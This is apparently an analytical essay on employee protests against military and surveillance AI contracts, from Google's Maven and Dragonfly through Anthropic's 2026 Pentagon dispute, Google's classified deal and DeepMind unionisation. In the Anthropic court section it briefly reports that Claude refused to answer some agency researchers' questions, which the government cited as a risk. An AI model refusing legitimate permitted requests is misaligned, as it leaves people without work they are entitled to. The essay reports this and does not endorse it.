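Google withdrew gradually. Kraus (2026), reviewing Manson's book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reports that Google's algorithms supported American forces in Afghanistan until the contract ended, and that the Maven team then kept using them while another company maintained them. That arrangement ended in early 2020, when Apple bought the company and stopped its work on Maven.

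Google also continued to sell some services to the project. In an email obtained by The Intercept (2019), senior vice president Kent Walker said that the new contractor would run some of its work on Google's ordinary cloud servers, and that Google's ethics reviewers had approved this. By July 2019, some staff were complaining that Google still supplied AI to the Pentagon and police indirectly, by supporting other companies with money and technology (The Intercept, 2019).

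Cukor had also wanted Google to build what Manson calls a "Google Earth for war", a digital map on which an officer could click an object the software had found and get its coordinates. When Google decided to leave, he rang Palantir, which needed persuading because it wanted to analyse the data as well as display it. Over six months, Palantir built a pilot in competition with other companies. AI News (2019), citing Business Insider, reported that December that Palantir had taken up the Maven work. Microsoft and Amazon also contributed.

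The Pentagon didn't scale back its plans to what it could do without Google. According to a Defense Department budget document, it requested $221.2 million for Maven for fiscal 2020, the first full year after Google's contract ended, but projected only about $45 million a year after that. The 2020 request was close to what Google's sales team had predicted.

The Maven Smart System, which grew out of Palantir's pilot, is now far larger than the project that Google's staff objected to. The Pentagon gave Palantir a $480 million contract for the system in May 2024. A year later, the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling by $795 million to nearly $1.3 billion (DefenseScoop, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) found the system in every combatant command, the regional and functional headquarters that run American operations. In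 March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make it a permanent programme with its own budget line by the end of September, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026).

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimates in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that the system has about 80,000 users, up from 20,000 in May 2025. The estimate relies partly on Palantir's own claim about its growth. The center also says the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. Manson cautions that AI may not be the reason for the number of strikes.

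### Google's cloud bid and its Chinese search engine

In October 2018, Google withdrew from the competition for the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract, days before bids were due. It said that it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new AI principles, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it didn't have.

Staff may have contributed to the second reason as well as the first. Earlier that year, nine engineers in the cloud division had refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates a customer's data from everyone else's and that sensitive government work often requires. Bloomberg reported that managers postponed it or reduced its scope. The engineers could achieve this because they were senior, understood the system and had allies among their colleagues. But Google was unlikely to win the contract, so withdrawing cost it less than the contract's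 $10 billion value.

Microsoft won the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract in 2019, after bidding despite an anonymous open letter from staff asking it not to. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021 after a long legal fight with Amazon. In December 2022, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle won shares of its replacement, worth up to $9 billion, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Google had gone about four years without a large Pentagon cloud contract, but it missed little revenue because no company carried out JEDI.

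Google's Dragonfly, a censored search app for China, is the clearest case of a project that stopped. It wasn't a government contract, but Google needed Beijing's approval to launch it. After The Intercept exposed the project in August 2018, about 1,400 employees signed a letter demanding more openness about such work, and hundreds later publicly called for its cancellation. Jack Poulson, a research scientist, resigned, as did several others. In July 2019, a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had terminated Dragonfly.

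The Intercept's later reporting suggests that an internal dispute did more damage to Dragonfly than the petitions did. The project's engineers had been studying searches from a Chinese website that Google owned, without telling the privacy team. When the privacy staff found out and objected, the engineers lost access to the data and much of the work stalled. Privacy reviewers were harder to bypass than ordinary engineers because Google's rules required their approval. Politicians, including Vice President Mike Pence, had also attacked the project, so the cancellation can't be credited to staff alone. China already had censored search engines, such as Baidu, so cancelling Dragonfly changed Google's conduct more than it changed what Chinese users could find.

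### HoloLens and Rekognition

Microsoft and Amazon faced similar protests at about the same time and conceded nothing at first. In November 2018 Microsoft won a $479 million Army contract to develop a combat version of its HoloLens headset, which overlays digital images on what the wearer sees. In February 2019 at least 50 employees signed a letter asking Microsoft to cancel the contract. They objected that they had joined to build products for games and surgery, and that the Army wanted the headset to make soldiers more lethal. Chief executive Satya Nadella replied that Microsoft wouldn't withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect them.

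The Army expanded the headset programme in 2021 to as much as $21.9 billion over ten years. Then soldiers who tested the headset reported headaches and nausea, and Congress refused most of the money for a large order. In February 2025 Microsoft handed the programme to Anduril, a weapons company, and kept only the cloud computing. The headset's technical problems explain the handover much better than the earlier protests do.

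Amazon staff objected in June 2018 to the sale of Rekognition, the company's facial recognition software, to police. More than 450 had signed a letter by that October, according to an anonymous employee. Amazon kept selling the software to police until June 2020, when it suspended police use for a year, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. In 2021 it extended the ban indefinitely.

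Amazon gave no detailed reason for suspending police use of face recognition in its Rekognition software. Researchers had found that the software made more errors on darker-skinned women, civil liberties groups had campaigned for two years, and IBM had announced two days earlier that it was leaving the face recognition business. Staff had made the demand first, but two years of evidence and a national protest movement came between their letter and the decision. Police could still buy face recognition from other companies, such as Clearview AI. In early 2024, a Justice Department inventory listed an FBI project that used Rekognition to analyse images, though not necessarily to match faces.

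### Nimbus and the dismissals

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. That October, about 90 Google workers and 300 Amazon workers published an anonymous letter against it. Google said the contract wasn't aimed at highly sensitive or military work, but in April 2024 Time reported that Google was providing cloud services to Israel's defence ministry.

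A few days after that report, employees occupied offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, for several hours. Police arrested nine of them. Google fired 28 people the next day and about 50 in all, some of whom said they had only watched. Pichai told staff that the office was not a place to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics.

Israel had also prepared for this kind of pressure. When the finance ministry announced Nimbus, a lawyer there said the tender's terms prevented the companies from shutting down their services because of a boycott, or from refusing to serve particular government bodies. If so, Google couldn't have made even a partial concession without breaking the contract. A customer who expects staff to object can set contract terms that make it harder for the company to give in to them.

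### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft made the only significant concession of 2025, over its work for Israel. A staff group, No Azure for Apartheid (Azure is Microsoft's cloud business), wanted the company to end all its contracts with the Israeli military. Microsoft fired two organisers in October 2024 after they held a vigil at its headquarters, and two more employees lost their jobs after interrupting its fiftieth-anniversary event in April 2025. In May the company said reviews had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

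On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. Microsoft, whose terms forbade mass surveillance of civilians, announced a new review by an outside law firm nine days later. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, said the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had cut off some storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

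The press investigation was probably decisive. Nearly a year of protest had led to dismissals and a review that found nothing, but the article led to a partial cut-off within 50 days. Smith thanked The Guardian for its reporting and said Microsoft had needed outside information because it could not look at its customers' data.

But staff may have contributed to both parts of this. The journalists relied on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources inside the company. The employees who passed on information did not necessarily refuse any work. Protesters also pressed Microsoft during the second review by camping at its headquarters and occupying Smith's office, after which Microsoft fired several more of them. There is no way to tell whether Microsoft would have acted as quickly if its staff had stayed quiet.

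The concession was narrow, since Microsoft kept its other Israeli military contracts. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings within days of the article and planned to store them with Amazon.

### Google drops its weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles the commitments against weapons and surveillance that it had made six years and eight months earlier, after Maven. In a blog post, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and a colleague cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead AI development. Lovely recounts that when Time asked Hassabis whether he had compromised to keep working on advanced AI, he said no and pointed to geopolitical uncertainty.

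The old pledge had become harder to reconcile with Google's business after the company returned to Pentagon cloud work in 2022, and Google would later agree to classified military work. Staff had won the pledge as a company policy and had no means of enforcing it. Google's executives could delete it without anyone's permission, just as Pichai could publish it in 2018.

| Project | What staff demanded | Numbers | Employer's response | What became of the work | Did the concession last? |
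|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven (Google) | End the contract; never build warfare technology | Over 4,000 signatures, about 12 resignations | Let the contract expire; published AI principles | Palantir and others took over | Weapons pledge lasted until February 2025 |
| JEDI (Google) | No military use of their work | Nine engineers refused a feature, during the Maven protest | Withdrew its bid | Microsoft won it; the Pentagon cancelled it | Until December 2022 |
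| Dragonfly (Google) | Openness, then cancellation | About 1,400 signatures, several resignations | Ended the project | Stopped | Apparently yes |
| HoloLens (Microsoft) | Cancel the Army contract | At least 50 signatures | Refused | Moved to Anduril in 2025 | No concession |
| Rekognition (Amazon) | Stop sales to police | Over 450 signatures | Refused, then suspended police use two years later | Police used other suppliers | Indefinite since 2021 |
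| Nimbus (Google and Amazon) | End the contract | About 390 signatures in 2021; sit-ins in 2024 | Google fired about 50 people | Continued | No concession |
| Azure (Microsoft) | End all Israeli military contracts | A petition; dozens at sit-ins | Cut some services to one unit; fired protesters | The unit moved its recordings | No known reversal by the end of 2025 |

### What changed after 2018

Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, said that layoffs had weakened technology workers and made it harder to organise (Beatrice Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Google cut 12,000 jobs in January 2023. The layoffs made objectors easier to replace, because more engineers were looking for work, and made it harder for anyone who resigned to find another job. Laura Nolan also said that after Maven, Google shut down many internal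 mailing lists and its internal social network. These had let employees find out how many colleagues agreed with them, which matters a great deal if people refuse only when they expect others to.

The dismissals at Google and Microsoft also made it riskier to protest openly. In late 2025, over 1,000 Amazon employees anonymously signed a letter asking, among other things, that the company's AI not be used for violence, surveillance or mass deportation (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*). Amazon had announced some 14,000 corporate job cuts the month before. The signatories were less than 0.1% of its 1.5 million workers, most of whom work in warehouses.

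Meanwhile, the contracts became more valuable, and more companies competed for them. Manson considers the war in Ukraine a turning point because it showed officers that Maven was useful, and large language models gave every big AI company something to sell to the Pentagon. Many companies also began to put government work in separate teams so that people who objected could work elsewhere. This spares employees' consciences but weakens collective refusal, because the people who would refuse no longer do the work, as at MIT's missile laboratory in 1969.

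Executives' politics also shifted, at least in public. Pichai, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta sat near the front at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, two weeks before Google dropped its pledge. But a company that sells to the government has reasons to please any president, and Google had already returned to Pentagon cloud work under Joe Biden.

These changes explain less than they seem to, because most employers were already refusing staff demands in 2018 and 2019. Microsoft and Amazon were competing for the same scarce engineers as Google, but their executives rejected the demands outright. Bezos said in October 2018 that America would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department. Google was the exception, with an unusually large number of objectors, a tradition of open argument and very little military business to lose,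 but by 2025 it had come to resemble its competitors.

### Two readings of Maven

On one reading, the protest against Maven failed. The Pentagon got its system, and kept using Google's algorithms for a while after Google left. Manson found that Maven's team had been trying from early on to put AI on drones, and perhaps missiles. The protesters were therefore right about where the project might lead, but they did not stop it, and may even have made it harder to stop. One member of the Maven team told Manson that the work "brought Palantir back to life" when its Pentagon business was fading. Palantir has built its business around military and intelligence customers, and its staff have less reason to object to them than Google's did.

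The other reading is that the protest delayed the Pentagon's work and changed what Google would do for almost seven years. Kraus calls Google's departure a major setback for Maven. In 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians by mistake. A member of the Maven team claimed that they would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the work. But he had reason to think well of his own project, and he can't know that the software, whose early detections were wrong more than half the time, would have changed the decision.

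Google's withdrawal delayed the targeting system by about two years at most. Google gave notice in June 2018, and the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing Palantir's system for targeting in 2020. The delay would have been two years only if Google's version could have been ready to test on the day it gave notice. Google would have needed much of that time itself, so the delay was probably months. There may have been no delay at all, since Palantir already knew the military's data better than Google did.

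Little happened in those months to limit how armies use AI. United Nations talks on autonomous weapons had still not produced an agreed definition of autonomy. The Pentagon, however, adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, after its advisory board had consulted on them for more than a year. The Google revolt was part of the background, but it is unclear how much it contributed.

The norm is better evidence of success, but it didn't spread far. It kept Google out of JEDI and out of openly building weapons, while Microsoft and Amazon continued with military work. Some AI companies that became prominent later started with similar restrictions. OpenAI banned military use of its models until January 2024, and Meta's licence for its Llama models banned military use until November 2024, when Meta made an exception for American agencies. Neither company has said that Maven was the reason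 for its restrictions, and both relaxed them before Google did.

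## Refusals over classified military AI in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic itself, rather than its staff, refused to give the Pentagon permission for "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic already supplied the models under a contract that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a human decision. A day after Anthropic said it would keep both limits, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

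The word "lawful" offers less protection than it seems. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, argues in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) that legislators wrote surveillance law without AI in mind, so the government can legally use AI to profile people on a huge scale. He thinks the government could also lawfully build autonomous weapons.

### How the Pentagon answered Anthropic

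On 9 January the Pentagon gave all its AI contractors 180 days to accept the new terms, according to Turner. It then gave Anthropic a shorter deadline, Friday 27 February, and threatened to label the company a supply chain risk if it refused. Anthropic did so on 26 February. The next day, OpenAI announced its deal and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the label. He issued the formal decision four days later, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

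OpenAI said its agreement protected the same two limits. If so, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI what it had just rejected from Anthropic, and the dispute was about something else. But some analysts found wide loopholes in the agreement's text, which would mean the Pentagon found a supplier that would settle for weaker wording. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the latter view and called OpenAI's approach "safety theater", Fortune (2026) reported in March.

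Fortune (2026) later reported that the Pentagon told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Hegseth at first claimed that contractors had to give up Claude even for non-military work. He backed down, but Turner thinks the claim had already frightened some of Anthropic's business customers.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, threw out one designation as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other, two to one. The law firm Steptoe explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) that, in the majority's view, the second law doesn't require a supplier to have hostile motives. Hegseth only needed a reasonable concern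 that Claude might fail the military during an operation. The government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use.

The judges therefore accepted that a possible refusal was itself a security risk. Another law firm's analysis, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), notes that Anthropic had since resolved the problems with Claude's refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivery. The majority still found enough risk in the fact that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Almost any AI company trains its own models and could update them, so the next one that wants to set limits has to consider whether the Pentagon will exclude it too.

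On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that companies can't promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may get them excluded. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The label remains in effect until a court rules otherwise.

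At first, the Pentagon couldn't do without Claude. It used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed, according to CNBC reporting cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that it no longer used Claude for "war activities" or in its supply chain, which leaves room for other uses. He also complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. That is far broader than the two uses Anthropic says it objected to, so the two sides disagree about what the company refused.

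In March, Turner had thought the designation could destroy Anthropic's sales to businesses. The day before Michael's interview, the company went public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. Anthropic had enough other customers to survive losing this one, but few individual researchers who refuse have such a good alternative.

### Staff at the rival companies

Anthropic's refusal could keep the Pentagon from getting a frontier model without those limits only if its competitors also refused. Employees at Google and OpenAI pushed for this in an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to stand together and refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

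Early on, The Decoder reported nearly 50 signatures from OpenAI and 175 from Google. On 27 February, the day of the deadline, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) put the total at more than 200. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. Around the end of the month, *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*, from the much less established site WrittenlyHub, listed 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI. Fortune reported nearly 900 by 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later reported almost a thousand. Hundreds of people therefore signed after OpenAI had made its deal.

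On 9 March a smaller group signed an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders advise a court, in support of Anthropic's lawsuit. Turner counts 18 signatures from Google DeepMind. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models, also signed, though the company itself had stayed silent. Microsoft filed its own brief, but Google did not, although Turner urged its lawyers to.

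The brief seems to have worried the Pentagon more than it worried Google. Turner quotes a New York Times report of 18 March, in which people familiar with the talks said some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven in 2018 after employees protested. According to the report, the researchers' signatures revived the officials' fear that Google would agree to a contract and then back out.

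### Turner's attempt to raise the cost

Turner began his campaign in January over Google's sales to immigration agencies, after federal officers killed two people. It grew when he realised Google might sign a military deal without limits. He assumed Google would ignore another petition and hardly notice if 100 ordinary engineers quit. But he believed AI teams depend on a few stars who are very hard to replace, so he thought he might need only ten people, or even one. He settled on Dean, whose departure he thought could leave the Gemini project in shambles.

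He also had a reason to prefer a threat to leave from one person over a threat from ten. If several senior employees threatened to leave, Google could offer some of them retention bonuses of perhaps $15 million. Once a few accepted, the others would expect to achieve nothing by leaving and would stay too, like the participants in the mouse experiments. A single star's threat can't fail this way, but it depends on that particular person being willing to make it.

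Turner tried to make it easier for Dean to act. He posted about the dispute in an internal discussion channel, where more than 125 colleagues responded with a heart. He then wrote to them privately, and within a day or two about 250 people had signed a petition asking Dean to act. Several senior employees also told Turner that they would take a firm stand if Dean did. This gave objectors an easy way to find one another, which had become harder since Google closed many of its mailing lists.

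Turner also spent his holidays writing a 25-page proposal that Dean could take to Pichai. Its contract wording would allow uses such as missile defence but rule out autonomous targeting without human control. A review body appointed by the chief scientist would advise on contracts, and Google would have to tell all its AI staff once a year about any advice it had overruled. Turner gave the cloud division two of the seven seats and capped delays at ten days so that the people selling the contracts would have fewer objections.

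Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March. He won't describe the conversation, except to say that Dean did not take up his suggestion of heading the review body. Turner infers that Dean never threatened to resign, because he would have expected such a threat to produce at least some binding terms. This is weak evidence, since Dean could have made the threat and then stayed when Google refused to agree to any.

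In April Turner sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, who asked him to get two senior policy staff to evaluate it. They passed him to their subordinates, who told him an answer would take months. Meanwhile, senior managers kept assuring him that Google would never sign an "all lawful use" deal. They may well have believed it, but their assurances also gave worried colleagues a reason to wait until it was too late to object.

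### Google signs

In late April, over 600 Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to turn down all classified work. They argued that this was the only way to be sure nobody would use Google's AI for extremely harmful purposes, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Turner signed the letter, although he thought a ban on all classified work drew the line in the wrong place. Then, on 27 April, news broke that Google had signed a deal for classified work, which Turner learned from a group chat at 11:45 p.m.

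The agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for any lawful purpose. The Information reported that it excludes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but gives Google no right to control or veto what the government does, according to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*. Turner points out that the exclusion is worded as "should not", and he considers it unenforceable. According to Fortune, he also wrote that Google had promised to change its safety filters if the government asked.

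Even if the clause were binding, it would forbid less than Anthropic's contract did, because Google lets the customer decide how much oversight is appropriate. Google would also struggle to detect a breach, since the military runs the models on classified networks cut off from Google's own.

Google replied that it was "proud" to be one of the AI companies supporting national security. A spokesperson told Business Insider that Google remained committed to a consensus among companies and government against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight" (reported in Mint's *Google promised never to build AI weapons*). The Pentagon also says it will not use AI for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic spying, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump Pentagon AI Deal*.

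If both sides mean this, a binding clause would have ruled out few of the operations the Pentagon actually plans. The Pentagon may still have had a reason to resist one, because a supplier that can enforce a limit can also dispute, in the middle of a war, whether an operation breaches it. The government described this danger in court. The staff wanted a limit precisely so that the supplier could object.

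### The people who left

René Mayrhofer, who directed Android security at Google, told colleagues on 18 May that he was resigning over the deal. Turner left in June, and when he published his essay in July, he knew of nobody else who had resigned for that reason.

Two more DeepMind researchers followed in October. One of them, research scientist Andreas Kirsch, had said in April that he was "incredibly ashamed" of the agreement. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* reports that he told the BBC Google's oversight was not good enough to deploy AI safely in classified settings. He also said that current models were not robust enough for such use.

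Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids. She stopped working the day after Google announced the agreement, using sick leave and holiday, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Her resignation letter urged colleagues to "stay human". She wrote that she no longer expected the company's technology to do society more good than harm, a broader objection than Kirsch's doubts about oversight.

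Those who left say Google mostly did not act on objections. Turner sent emails and memos that got no reply or had no effect. Liguori told Bloomberg in the spring that Google had answered workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust its leaders. Mayrhofer wrote that top managers were making the decisions without any internal debate. Google says that employees have dedicated channels for ethical concerns and that it forbids retaliation. Both claims could be true even if the channels have no influence on which contracts Google signs. But the critical accounts come from people who resigned after their objections failed, and someone who found the channels useful would have less reason to write about them.

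Far fewer people are known to have resigned over the classified agreement than over Maven, and the April letter had less than a sixth as many signatures as the Maven petition. Google therefore had less reason to fear a larger revolt. It also had much more to lose by refusing, as the Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic had shown.

Dean did leave in August, to found a company with several colleagues. Google will invest in it, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Turner praises Dean for honouring a 2018 pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons, but admits that no public information connects his departure to the Pentagon. Dean left more than three months after the Pentagon deal was signed, too late to use the threat of leaving to prevent it.

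*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that DeepMind is now looking at amending existing contracts after Liguori published its employment agreement for researchers, which barred them from criticising the company for life. This is the one measurable result of her resignation. Amending the contracts wouldn't restrict any military use, but it could let the next person who resigns explain why, which Rotblat could not do when he left Los Alamos.

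### The union at DeepMind

DeepMind's London staff have tried to gain bargaining power by organising their objections through unions. In April, Communication Workers Union (CWU) members there voted 98 per cent in favour of seeking recognition. In early May, staff asked Google to recognise the CWU and another union, Unite, as representatives of at least 1,000 employees. Only CWU members voted in April, so the result doesn't show how many of the 1,000 agree.

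Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists their demands:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the American military;
- the return of the pledge not to build AI weapons or surveillance tools;
- an independent body to oversee ethics;
- a right for individuals to refuse to contribute to a project on moral grounds.

An individual right to refuse would stop few projects by itself, since managers could reassign the work. The right would matter more if it made refusing safe enough that many people did so.

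DeepMind employees also discussed "research strikes", in which they would keep their jobs but abstain from work likely to improve core products such as Gemini significantly. One employee told The National that staff would consider this if negotiations failed (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026). Google can get around ordinary objectors by moving military work to a willing team, but this would not work against a research strike, because the strikers would be withholding improvements to the model that all Google's customers use. If competitors are only months behind or ahead, even a short loss of progress could hurt Google. But it would take many researchers to slow progress, and managers might find it hard to tell a strike from a slow month, which would weaken the threat.

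Talks about voluntary recognition produced no agreement. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that settles recognition disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that a CWU official said management had treated the talks as a box-ticking exercise, while Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith from the outset. On 1 December Steinhorn reported that the office, which she put at 1,200 people, would vote soon. Liguori told Steinhorn that she was not claiming a strike was close.

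Even if staff win the ballot, they might not gain the right to refuse work. DeepMind argues the union could bargain only over matters such as holiday pay and hours, not over which contracts people work on. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) also notes that British law limits unions' influence to things like working conditions. Staff could still use a recognised union to organise, and Google might concede more than the law requires to keep researchers it can't easily replace. Steinhorn's sources say the company worries a good deal about losing people, but these sources support the union and have an interest in saying so.

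### Whether only the supplier changed

By early May the Pentagon had agreements with seven AI companies. Turner concedes that if Google had refused as well, Elon Musk's xAI would still have supplied its models. One willing company could therefore make all the others' refusals ineffective, provided its model was good enough for the job.

Anthropic's competitors did not replace it completely. The military kept using Claude in a war after the break. The former officials who supported Anthropic in court also pointed out that the Pentagon remained interested in Mythos, the company's model for finding and repairing software vulnerabilities. Michael himself had said in May that Mythos needed separate handling across the government because of these abilities. The refusal deprived the Pentagon of some capability and caused it some trouble, but there is no sign that the Pentagon had to pay the other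 suppliers more.

Google signed two months after OpenAI. Google's employees may have caused part of that delay by making the Pentagon hesitate, though ordinary bargaining could also explain it. Either way, the delay mattered little to the Pentagon, which had OpenAI's models in the meantime.

The effect on contract wording is harder to judge. Google's agreement at least mentions the two uses that Anthropic refused, and OpenAI felt it had to claim that it had protected the same limits. The two companies might not have done this if Anthropic had given in quietly. Pressure from Google's own staff seems to have added very little, since Turner considers Google's terms weaker than OpenAI's even though the staff had two more months to campaign.

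Turner mentions that Google did stop bidding for one contract this year, for work on drones, apparently after an internal ethics review. But ethics reviewers, like the privacy staff who held up Dragonfly, can block a project only if they know what it involves. Under the classified agreement, the Pentagon doesn't have to tell Google which lawful purposes it has in mind.

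## Who is left when cautious researchers leave

When Turner and Liguori resigned from Google DeepMind over its military agreement, the company lost two people who might have argued against the next one. Whoever takes their jobs may do the work just as well but never make that argument. If the most worried people leave, those who remain are less worried on average, even though nobody has changed their mind. This selection effect also applies to hiring, because the replacements know what the company does and have accepted the job anyway.

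### Exit, voice and evaporative cooling

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. He worried that exit weakens voice, as when the parents who care most about education, who are often the first to take their children out of a failing state school, would also have complained most effectively.

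But Hirschman thought voice needs the possibility of exit too, because managers listen more carefully to people who could leave. Someone who resigns at the first disappointment never gets to use that threat. He also saw that people can postpone leaving for too long. An official who thinks a war is disastrous will suffer its consequences whether or not he resigns, so the worse the policy becomes, the more he feels he must stay and restrain it. Hirschman had in mind the American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War and kept their posts.

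Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, compared a group's loss of its doubters to a method of cooling trapped atoms. The fastest atoms escape with more than their share of the energy, so the remaining atoms are colder. In the same way, a shock to a group drives out the doubters who had been restraining the rest. The remaining members then hear mostly from each other and may become more extreme, so the group's average view can shift further than the departures alone would move it.

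His evidence is anecdotal. One example comes from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book about a group that expected a flying saucer to rescue its members from a flood. In 2025 Thomas Kelly argued from archival papers that the group broke up soon after the prophecy failed, contrary to what the book claimed. Kelly's account weakens the idea that the people who stay become more extreme. But whether or not the book's story is true, a group becomes less cautious on average when its most cautious members leave, even if nobody who stays changes their mind.

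### Thirty people who would back a delay

Imagine a company with 100 researchers and a rule that forces a safety review if 25 of them back a delay. Thirty would. Ten of the 30 resign, and the company replaces them from a pool in which one person in ten would back a delay. On average, one of the newcomers does, so the number is now

30 − 10 + 1 = 21,

and the review fails.

On average, the company could have lost five of the 30 and still had just enough support for a review. For ten departures to be harmless, at least five of the ten newcomers would have to back a delay. With this pool, the chance of that is about 1 in 600.

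Now suppose the ten talk to the other 20 before resigning, and all 30 threaten to leave together. There are already enough of them to trigger a review, but the managers could ignore its findings or abolish the rule. Say a delay would cost the company $300 million, and each resignation $15 million in recruitment and lost work. The company would rather accept ten resignations, at $150 million, than delay, but it would rather delay than lose all 30 people, at $450 million. The threat works if the managers believe that more than 20 people will carry it out.

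| What the 30 do | Number who would back a delay afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All stay | 30 | Review, which managers may ignore |
| Ten resign | 21 | No review |
| All threaten to resign, and the company gives way | 30 | Delay |
| All threaten to resign, the company refuses, and all go | 3 | No review |

If the threat works, all 30 are still there for the next dispute, but if it fails, only about three people who would back a delay remain, far fewer than if ten had left quietly. The 30 therefore need to be fairly sure of one another's resolve before they make the threat.

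Hiring can also reduce the share of researchers who would back a delay, even if nobody leaves. If the company triples to 300 researchers by hiring from the same pool, 50 of them would back a delay. That is 17 per cent, down from 30, and not enough if the rule requires a quarter of the staff. An engineer who left OpenAI in 2025 said it had grown from 1,000 to 3,000 employees in about a year, as reported in Mako's *לא ישנו 7 שבועות*. Growth on that scale could reduce a cautious minority's share more than a few resignations would.

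### The departures that founded Anthropic

Around the end of 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with several colleagues, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. They disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about safety, among other things. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work on language models there, left in January 2021 to start a non-profit research centre. (Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend.)

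OpenAI hired Jan Leike from DeepMind that same month to lead alignment research. In 2023 it announced a Superalignment team to study how to control systems much more capable than people, and pledged 20 per cent of its computing power to the work, according to The Next Web. So two and a half years after a wave of cautious people left, the company was promising more for safety than before. Although the promise doesn't show how much influence the new staff had, it does show that a company can recruit cautious people if it wants to, in which case the pool of replacements isn't as uniform as in the example.

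The founders of Anthropic were cautious researchers who left to start a company where they could set the rules. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within eight months. Anthropic's example was not the only influence, because the British government had also been asking for such policies.

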